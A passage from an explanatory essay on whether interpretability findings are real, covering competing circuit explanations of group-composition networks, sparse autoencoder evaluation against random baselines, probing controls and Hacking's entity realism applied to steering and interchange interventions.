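Draw an arrow from the centre of the triangle to each corner. The six matrices rotate and reflect the triangle, but they only ever exchange the three arrows among themselves. Wu and colleagues found that the number a neuron gets from an input $x$ has the form

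$$b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the matrix for $x$, $b$ is one of the arrows and $a$ is some fixed vector. (These are not the inputs $a$ and $b$ above.) The formula turns $b$ into one of the three arrows and measures how far that arrow points along $a$. The number is therefore a combination of the entries of a representation's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. It can also take only three values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues had found.

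Neither pattern implies the other, but Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both must have this form. They also described how the neurons work together, which the earlier papers had left partly unexplained. Every pair of arrows has a neuron, and all the neurons use the same $a$. The network's score for a candidate then depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. For some representations, they proved that the right answer always gets the highest score.

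Their account also explains a puzzling result from 2023. Networks trained on $S_5$ learned the standard representation much more often than another representation with matrices of the same size. The smallest suitable set of arrows for the standard representation has five, which requires 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has ten, which requires 100. This is good evidence for the arrows, because the earlier team recorded the pattern without knowing about them.

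Here, researchers kept the representations but replaced the claim about what the network did with them, much as Dirac kept his equation when he stopped saying the holes were protons and proposed a new particle.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a better test than whether an explanation seemed to fit. They used a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input.

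They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. It first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and the differences could reduce this lead by at most 3, the right answer must still be ahead in the real network. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the lead is larger than the most it could be reduced.

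A wrong explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one, because the program measures the idealised network against the real one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that the method therefore rewards both accuracy and simplicity, since an accurate explanation brings the guarantee closer to the network's real accuracy and a simple one shortens the proof.

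The researchers trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and compared three ways of calculating a guarantee:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | Not given |
| Arrows | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for the arrows combines very different results, with a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not follow their account. Some used different vectors $a$ for different pairs of arrows, and others had no neuron for some pairs. In the 55 networks without either fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. They identified the faults after seeing where the proofs failed, so this second average somewhat overstates how well their account does, although anyone can check the weights for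 these faults.

All 100 networks, including those for which the proof failed, had both patterns that the earlier teams had described. The patterns were therefore real but were not a full explanation. Wu and colleagues had also thought they understood more of the networks than they did, until they tried to write the proofs.

The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence against that explanation than it looks, because Stander and colleagues had not specified everything a proof needs. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about whatever was missing, and they concede that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much better evidence for an explanation than a low one is against it. But a high guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is the only good one, since another might support an equally good proof.

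Testing every input took about two seconds, so nobody needed these proofs to measure the networks' accuracy. Large language models have far too many possible inputs to test them all, so proofs would be much more useful for them, but also much harder to produce. Gross and colleagues studied one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers, and even in these simple models, small errors that the explanation didn't account for built up and weakened the guarantee.

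More recent work derives some of the patterns from how networks learn. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training almost always drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (or a closely related pair). It also proves that each neuron ends up with the simplest possible combination of the matrix entries, the form $b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a$ above. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks combining a longer sequence of elements learn one irreducible representation at a time.

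The theorem by He and colleagues makes it seem much less likely that researchers simply read the representations into the weights. But it does not require $b$ to belong to a small set of arrows, so it doesn't explain the cosets. It also applies to networks that square each neuron's total, not to those in the dispute, and relies on an approximation that holds while the network's scores are small.

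### Counting the explanations

If a network with one hidden layer can support two plausible accounts, larger networks might support many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one fits a given network. They used networks small enough to count the explanations that fit.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tried every way of deleting parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. They found about 536 such interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

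They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might carry it out. A place counted as a match only if changing its activations had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. This test comes from *causal abstraction*, a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a network. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed for XOR, and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

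The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they put the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so the 45,543 explanations contain fewer than 45,543 different algorithms for computing XOR. But some explanations use different algorithms, and those can't all describe what the network does.

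Researchers have found similar results in language models, which are too large for anyone to count every explanation. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. After finding one circuit, they searched for another and penalised any overlap with the first. Each circuit used about 4% of the network's connections and got every example right, but the two shared only 96 connections out of 2,351.

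But when Chen and colleagues removed either circuit, the rest of the network was right only about 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still contained over nine tenths of the other circuit's connections. The two circuits are therefore not simply spare copies of each other. Either the few connections they share matter a great deal, or a circuit that works in isolation can fail when the rest of the network is running.

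Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested much smaller parts of language models. One question was a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question made "Simba" more likely than "Scar". Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and tried all 4,096 subsets of them. In one model, overwriting the full set changed the answer to 10 questions, and for 3 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. The figures for two other models were 7 of 10 and 7 of 8.

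Different circuits can perform the same computation, though. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of their performance. The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by applying them to small networks known to use two separate methods. Some of the variety in other studies probably also comes from the search procedure keeping one redundant connection rather than another.

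### Narrowing the choice

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small example that shows why. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the same input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces this behaviour, and so does an equally simple circuit with only B.

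An experiment can distinguish between the explanations. If researchers set A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that only B matters. Setting B to 1 instead contradicts the explanation that only A matters, which leaves only the explanation that includes both parts. This is easy with two parts, but in a large network researchers don't know beforehand which changes will tell the explanations apart.

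In the group dispute, Stander and colleagues ran careful experiments, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated them on a network they knew could not fit the coset account. The experiments could therefore count against the matrix account without distinguishing cosets from other possibilities.

Training a network on more tasks may also reduce the number of explanations that fit it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, presumably because the networks had less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that a heavily used part of a language model has fewer explanations than a toy network with capacity to spare. But the number did not fall significantly beyond four gates.

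Some of the remaining differences may not be worth resolving. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could do the same with equally successful explanations, but someone who believes that the network really carries out one particular algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others.

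## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders structure or artefact?

Since 2023, researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to list candidate features of language models without deciding beforehand what to look for. An SAE rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from its dictionary, and many of these directions seem to represent recognisable things, such as legal language or the Golden Gate Bridge. But an SAE produces such sums from any activations. Several groups have found that SAEs get similar scores when parts of them are left random, or when the network they describe is untrained.

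The usual scores therefore can't show which directions, if any, are part of the network's own computation. Whether networks store features the way SAEs assume is a separate question, and the best evidence on it doesn't come from SAEs.

### More features than dimensions

The residual stream of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so it can have at most 2,304 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. A language model presumably represents more features than that. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks fit in the extra features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This works if few features are active at once.

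In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

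Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, projecting onto the five directions in turn gives

$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31$$

The second and fifth features seem slightly active although they are absent. Elhage and colleagues call this *interference*. A network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then using the *ReLU* function to replace negative results with zero, which leaves only the first feature.

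If the first and third features are both active, this stops working. Each now reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the second, which lies between them, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the subtraction, only the absent feature is left. But if each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, no more than one is active on

$$0.9^5 + 5\times0.1\times0.9^4 \approx 92\%$$

of inputs, so the network may do better by accepting some errors than by dropping three features.

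Random directions interfere much less in larger spaces. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they interfere. For two random directions in $n$ dimensions, its size is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, which for Gemma-2-2B is 1/48, or 0.02. The number of directions that can fit with every pairwise cosine below a small fixed limit grows exponentially with $n$.

Superposition would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results.

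### A method that can only find sums

An SAE takes an activation $h$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation, the *encoder*, produces a long list $z$ of numbers, one for each direction in the dictionary. The second, the *decoder*, adds up the directions in those amounts to get $\hat h$, a reconstruction of $h$. Training adjusts all the weights to make

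$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j$$

as small as possible on average. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises large or numerous entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. In a popular variant called TopK, the SAE instead keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero.

If $d_1, d_2, \dots$ are the directions in the dictionary, the reconstruction is

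$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots$$

with most of the $z$s at or near zero. The superposition hypothesis gives activations this form, but the SAE's output would have it whatever the activations contained. Given pure noise, the SAE would still return a short sum of directions for each vector, just with a worse reconstruction. Nothing in the design of Anderson's cloud chamber, by contrast, guaranteed that it would show a light positive particle.

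*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each type of SAE also builds in more specific assumptions. In a ReLU SAE, each direction responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. A TopK SAE can also separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of directions for every input, which suits concepts that all vary in the same number of dimensions. Real concepts may differ in this respect, since days of the week seem to need two dimensions and some other concepts only one. In tests on artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions, and a new type designed to handle both problems found some of them.

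Curved shapes are particularly difficult for SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to describe such a shape. A method can find a few directions whose combinations include the whole shape, as SAEs do, or it can mark points along the shape. An SAE given the circle of months will return a list of directions, and someone will have to notice separately that they belong to a circle.

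### The case for the features

The content of the dictionary might be evidence of structure in the network, although the form of the sum is not evidence for anything. The training loss doesn't reward directions for being meaningful to people, so if thousands of them are, this needs an explanation. A natural one is that the SAE has found features the network uses.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers built this case. In 2023 they found interpretable directions in a small language model that they could not see by looking at single neurons. In 2024 they did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million directions. These included directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Many responded to the same idea in different languages, and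 in images as well as text. One kind responded both to code with security flaws and to general discussion of such flaws, which is hard to explain by shared words.

People can't describe millions of directions by hand, so researchers use language models. One model reads passages that activate a direction and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict whether the direction will be active on other passages, and the share of correct predictions is one common *interpretability score*. Anthropic's researchers treated the descriptions as hypotheses and did not believe that every direction had a single clear meaning.

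Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results with public SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1. They found interpretable directions but had trouble distinguishing those with similar themes. Their title refers to a direction for coffee that also responded to coffins, a word with the same first four letters. Such an example is evidence against the label rather than the direction, but people who use SAEs usually rely on the labels.

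### Planting the answer

No one has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active directions.

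| SAE type | Features recovered when all were equally common | Features recovered when some were much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the simpler setting, the BatchTopK dictionary came close to only 3 of the 3,200 features, but its reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. TopK's success shows that the features could be found. The other three types had learned different directions that reconstructed the activations reasonably well.

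The second setting is more realistic, because some features were active on one activation in 16 and others on fewer than one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, even without the rare features, because the most common tenth of the features supplied about 63% of all the activity. Missing rare features is less serious than missing nearly all features when they are equally common, but it still matters to anyone who hopes to use an SAE to find a rare, dangerous behaviour.

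The features in this test were independent, unlike those in real text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a larger test with 16,384 known features, many of which could be active only when a more general feature was also active. Good reconstruction was again poor evidence that an SAE had found the right features. One type of SAE, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstructions by exploiting the interference between overlapping directions, without learning the features that caused it.

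### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B. They couldn't check the features directly, so they tested how well an SAE could score when it couldn't learn part of what it is supposed to learn. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random. In a second, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random, which largely determined when each direction was active.

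The best partly random SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. For *sparse probing*, the researchers picked the single direction that best matched a concept, such as a person's profession, and used it to classify texts. The partly random SAE scored 0.69 and the fully trained one 0.72. Partly random SAEs also did about as well as fully trained ones in a test that used the directions to edit facts in the model's output.

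These headline figures use whichever partly random version did best on each measure. None of them did that well on everything, as the results for one SAE type show:

| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 |

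A "near random" direction can also have learned a lot. If it keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, it can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two unrelated directions in this model would typically have a cosine of 0.02. In the version with random directions, the encoder could still learn when to activate each one, and probing and interpretability scores depend on that. The random encoder, which is the hardest test for those two measures, reached 0.64 in probing, where guessing gives 0.50, and only about 30% of its directions had an interpretability score above 0.7.

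So the fully trained SAEs had learned something, and the scores partly reflected it. But a dictionary of random directions, which can't be a list of the network's features, scored only 0.03 lower in probing. Researchers had been using the probing score as evidence that an SAE had found the right directions, but the score hardly depends on the directions. This was also true for TopK SAEs, even though they had succeeded with the planted features.

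### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A *null model* is a comparison system that lacks the structure in question, such as a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. For the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

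The difference between the two controls suggests that an SAE can find directions that reflect something real in the text that the network did not have to learn. Traces of the original words survive in a random network, as they did in the randomised BERT. A particular word is also absent from most passages, so the text is already sparse before the network processes it. An SAE can therefore pick out the activations that belong to one word and get a high score, because "the word *lion*" is an easy description to test.

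Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how many different tokens each direction responded to. In the trained models, directions from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models directions at every depth responded to only one or a few. The SAEs had therefore found different things in the two kinds of network, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

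However, the score was clearly lower for random networks than for trained ones in the smallest Pythia models, and in Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model. Other researchers had trained SAEs on networks that predict chess moves, and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess concepts, unlike words, needn't be rare.

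### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE uncovers the network's own features, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired up the directions that two SAEs had learned and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. SAEs with about 131,000 directions trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, while SAEs with about 33,000 trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

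Some of the unshared directions had clear meanings, so each run had apparently missed some interpretable features. Disagreement between runs may not mean, then, that an SAE has found nothing. SAEs trained with the penalty on $z$ agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs did, although TopK had done far better with planted features, so agreement is not a reliable sign that an SAE has found the right features.

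Two dictionaries can share no features and still describe the same space perfectly. For example, a dictionary of three directions in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, can express any point as a sum of positive amounts of at most two of them. So can a dictionary with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The nearest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so by the rule above the dictionaries have no features in common.

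In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 directions. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, a higher rate than in the earlier study, which had used larger dictionaries and a stricter matching rule. Most directions reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstructions and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many of the directions that always reappeared.

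Together, the unstable directions occupied a similar region of the space in every run. Some overlap was likely anyway, because the region's effective dimension was about 60% of the whole. Better evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked about as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues also made artificial data with features confined to a few dimensions, and the SAEs found the right region but not the individual features. For the unstable part of a dictionary, the region therefore seems to reflect the network, while the particular directions depend on the seed.

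### Reasoning, or the words that go with it

Other researchers have used SAEs to look for features that handle reasoning. They pick out the directions that are more active on texts in which a model works through a problem than on ordinary texts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested such candidates in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few words associated with each candidate into text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination.

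A language model searched for counterexamples to the remaining candidate reasoning features. It produced texts without reasoning that activated these features, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but no longer activated them. In the cases studied, the features seem to have tracked the vocabulary and style of reasoning more than reasoning itself.

The paper includes a mathematical argument that may explain this. Reasoning takes many forms, so the activations it produces vary in many dimensions, whereas a stock phrase is much the same every time. An SAE has to use few directions, so it does better by keeping the stock phrase. Models may still have an internal state for reasoning, but comparing two kinds of text is a poor way to find one, because the texts differ in so many other respects.

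### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers who train probes ran into similar problems earlier. A flexible enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned random labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. A probe's 95% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network if the same kind of probe reaches 90% on random labels, but much better evidence if it reaches only 60%.

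A control task tests the probe, but it doesn't rule out that the information might already have been in the input. To check, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on a trained network with the same probes on 100 randomised copies. The trained network's result is significant at the usual 5% level only if at most four of the copies match or beat it.

For sentiment in BERT, the probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained network, but they never did significantly better than on the random copies. For parts of speech, they did so only at the middle layers. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and random layers preserve it. A probe that fails this test leaves open whether training contributed anything.

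The paper also reports this comparison for probes that recover a place's latitude and longitude. In Pythia 160M, the probes could already recover about 45% of the variation from the vectors that enter the first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layer the difference between them was well beyond chance. The network had learned to represent geography, but its trained layers had added much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

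Even a probe that passes both tests shows only that information is present. A network that classifies film reviews might encode the lead actor's name because it is in the text, and a probe could read the name perfectly even though it has no effect on the classification. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and check whether the output changes.

### Four ways to get a dead salmon

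The researchers who scanned the salmon had tested many small regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, a thousand tests will produce about 50. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the name for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system that lacks the relevant mechanism, and argues that interpretability has deeper problems than a missing correction. It separates four kinds of failure:

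| Failure | What goes wrong | An example with SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Chance affects the result, through the sample, the seed or the number of tests | A score that changes when someone reruns the benchmark |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits well | A few separate directions used to describe a curved shape |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The two sets of three directions in a plane |
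| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researchers measured something other than what they claim | A good description of when a direction is active, offered as proof that the network computes with it |

The distinctions are useful because the failures need different remedies. More data and repeated runs reduce estimation error, and tests on random networks reveal many of the mismatches. None of these helps when several explanations fit equally well, which is the most serious problem according to the paper. Disagreement between seeds could come from estimation error or from several explanations fitting equally well. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training made dictionaries agree more, which suggests estimation error. But the shared regions in GPT-2 suggest that some of the disagreement would remain however long the training lasted.

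One could object that these are only faults in particular methods, and that better methods will remove them. The paper answers that the fixes so far, such as less flexible probes and random baselines, are standard statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. That is fair, but better methods could still remove the faults once someone builds them.

### Weak scores and better ones

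Defenders of SAEs can point out that a score that doesn't distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one is a poor measure, and so isn't evidence that features are absent. Korznikov and colleagues agree, describing their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports this defence by testing the benchmarks themselves. Two of the standard measures track how a probe changes when some of the SAE's directions are deleted. When many directions were deleted, scores on both measures got worse as SAEs trained for longer. Taken at face value, this would imply that it is better not to train the SAE at all. Chanin also compared four variants of one SAE type, training each three times. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded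 chance, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction.

When he repeated the standard probing test on a single SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, the score varied enough that two single runs would need to differ by about 0.035 to count as reliably different. In the comparison above, the gap between the trained SAE and the one with random directions was about 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the test is still too noisy to separate good dictionaries from slightly better ones. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five was much steadier.

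However, researchers had used the same scores as evidence that SAEs find real features, so if the scores are too weak to count against SAEs, they are also too weak to count in their favour. The remaining evidence is for individual directions, such as those that respond to one idea across languages and images. This evidence can be good, but researchers have to gather it separately for each direction, and it doesn't apply to the millions of others in the same dictionary.

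Better methods may well recover more. One SAE can find almost all of the planted features where another finds almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled directions from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and built new SAEs that were more stable and reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues propose their partly random SAEs as a standard for future work. If a new type of SAE beat them by a wide margin, which current SAEs have not yet done, that would be a reason to believe its features.

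### Superposition without sparse autoencoders

None of these results counts directly against superposition. The artificial activations were built with 3,200 features in superposition in 100 dimensions, and most SAE types still missed over nine tenths of those features, so an SAE can fail even where the hypothesis is true. A successful SAE does not confirm the hypothesis either, because SAEs are designed to represent activations as sparse combinations of features, whether or not the model does so.

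The best evidence for superposition comes from the small networks of Elhage and colleagues. They had chosen the features, so they could read each one's direction from the network's weights and see the pentagon without an SAE. For large models the evidence is less direct. The geometry shows that there is room for far more features than dimensions, much as Dirac's 1931 argument showed that anti-electrons could exist. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things also fit the superposition hypothesis, but Heap and colleagues note that such neurons are unsurprising even in a network with random weights.

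Whether a network is in superposition also depends on what counts as a feature. The circle of months can be described as twelve features packed into two dimensions, one for each month, or as a single feature, position in the year, whose two coordinates fit those dimensions exactly. Only the first description involves superposition. An SAE with enough directions would produce something like that description, because it can only represent features as a list of directions.

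## Does changing a feature and seeing an effect show that it is real?

The philosopher Ian Hacking became convinced that positrons were real when a physicist friend told him what he used them for. The friend was looking for loose quarks, whose electric charge would be a fraction of an electron's, on a superconducting niobium ball. He gradually changed the ball's charge, spraying it with positrons to raise the charge and electrons to lower it, and watched where the charge passed from negative to positive. If this happened a third of a unit away from zero instead of at zero, the ball carried a quark. Hacking concluded in 1983 that "if you can spray them then they are real" (quoted in the blog Oddly Influenced, 2025).

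Interpretability researchers often reason in a similar way. If changing a feature inside a network changes the output as expected, they tend to conclude that the feature is part of the network's own computation.

### What spraying positrons shows

Hacking's position is called *entity realism*. He did not set out his argument as a list of premises, and Boaz Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, finds five ways to read it. One plausible version goes like this:

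1. Physicists know some simple facts about what positrons do, such as how they change a charge. Hacking calls these "home truths", and they don't depend on accepting a whole theory.
2. Physicists use these facts to change something else reliably, in order to investigate a further question.
3. Nobody could do this with something that didn't exist.

The conclusion covers the positron but not any theory about it. This fits the history, since physicists still accepted the positron after they gave up Dirac's sea. *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* also quotes Hacking's suspicion that there could be "no final argument for or against realism at the level of representation". On his view, philosophers who argue about Dirac's successful prediction are looking for the evidence in the wrong place.

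He had some doubts about the niobium ball because the experiment used only the positron's charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity*, he preferred the example of Peggy II, a machine at Stanford that used several properties of electrons at once to study the weak nuclear force. The same entry objects that physicists had good reasons to believe in electrons long before anyone built such machines. In 1897, for example, J. J. Thomson measured the ratio of their mass to their charge. Physicists also accepted the positron in 1933 because of its tracks and energies, before anyone used it as a tool. Being able to use a thing is therefore not the only good reason to believe in it.

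*Manipulative success and the unreal* (Gelfert, 2003) describes a more serious problem that David Resnik raised. Hacking's friend could see the ball respond, but he needed other evidence that positrons were responsible. He had to accept an explanation of what his equipment did before he could say that he was using positrons, but Hacking had hoped to avoid relying on explanations.

Gelfert objects that people can also spray things that don't exist. In 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain found that a metal contact on a semiconductor behaved as if it were injecting positive particles. But electrons are the only particles that move through a semiconductor. Bardeen and Brattain had injected holes, much like those in Dirac's theory, except that the sea of electrons in a semiconductor is real. Engineers can control these holes as reliably as electrons, and according to Gelfert, no one could tell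 from the manipulation alone that they aren't particles.

The experimenter's success shows that something responded, but not what it was. So most of Gelfert's point stands even if holes are real patterns in the behaviour of many electrons.

### Two ways to change a network

*Steering* means adding a direction to an activation while the network is running. The toy activation for a gloomy sentence was (−1, 0.5, 2), and the direction for positive sentiment was (0.6, 0.8, 0). Adding three times this direction gives (0.8, 2.9, 2), which raises the sentiment reading from −0.2 to 2.8. That increase follows from the arithmetic alone, so the experiment is to let the network continue from the new activation and see whether it writes something more cheerful.

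An *interchange intervention* instead copies part of an activation from one run of the network into another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that is useful for seeing how this works. It receives two pairs of binary digits and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Let $a$ be 0 if the digits in the first pair are the same and 1 if they differ, and let $b$ be the same for the second pair. Two hidden neurons add up to $a$ and two others to $b$. The rest of the network then computes

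$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a-b| - 0.99\,(a+b)\big)$$

where 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

Suppose we run the network on 00 10 and then on 10 11. We go back to the first run, replace the two neurons for $a$ with their values from the second, and let the network finish:

| Run | $a$ | $b$ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| 10 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
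| 00 10, with $a$ from the other run | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The answer is now "yes", although both original inputs gave "no". We would expect this if the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results. If the copied neurons only stored the final answer, the answer should still have been "no".

Intervening in a network takes much less skill than spraying positrons. Anyone can add any direction to an activation, even a random one, and a large enough change will nearly always have some effect. Korznikov and colleagues found that their partly random sparse autoencoders edited facts as well as fully trained ones did, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. An effect is good evidence for a feature only if the researcher's description predicted it and other plausible descriptions did not.

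Even then, the evidence covers only the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes a model refuse requests. A successful experiment shows that the edit changes refusals on prompts like those in the test, but not that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the edit will work against a new way of tricking the model.

### Steering round the week

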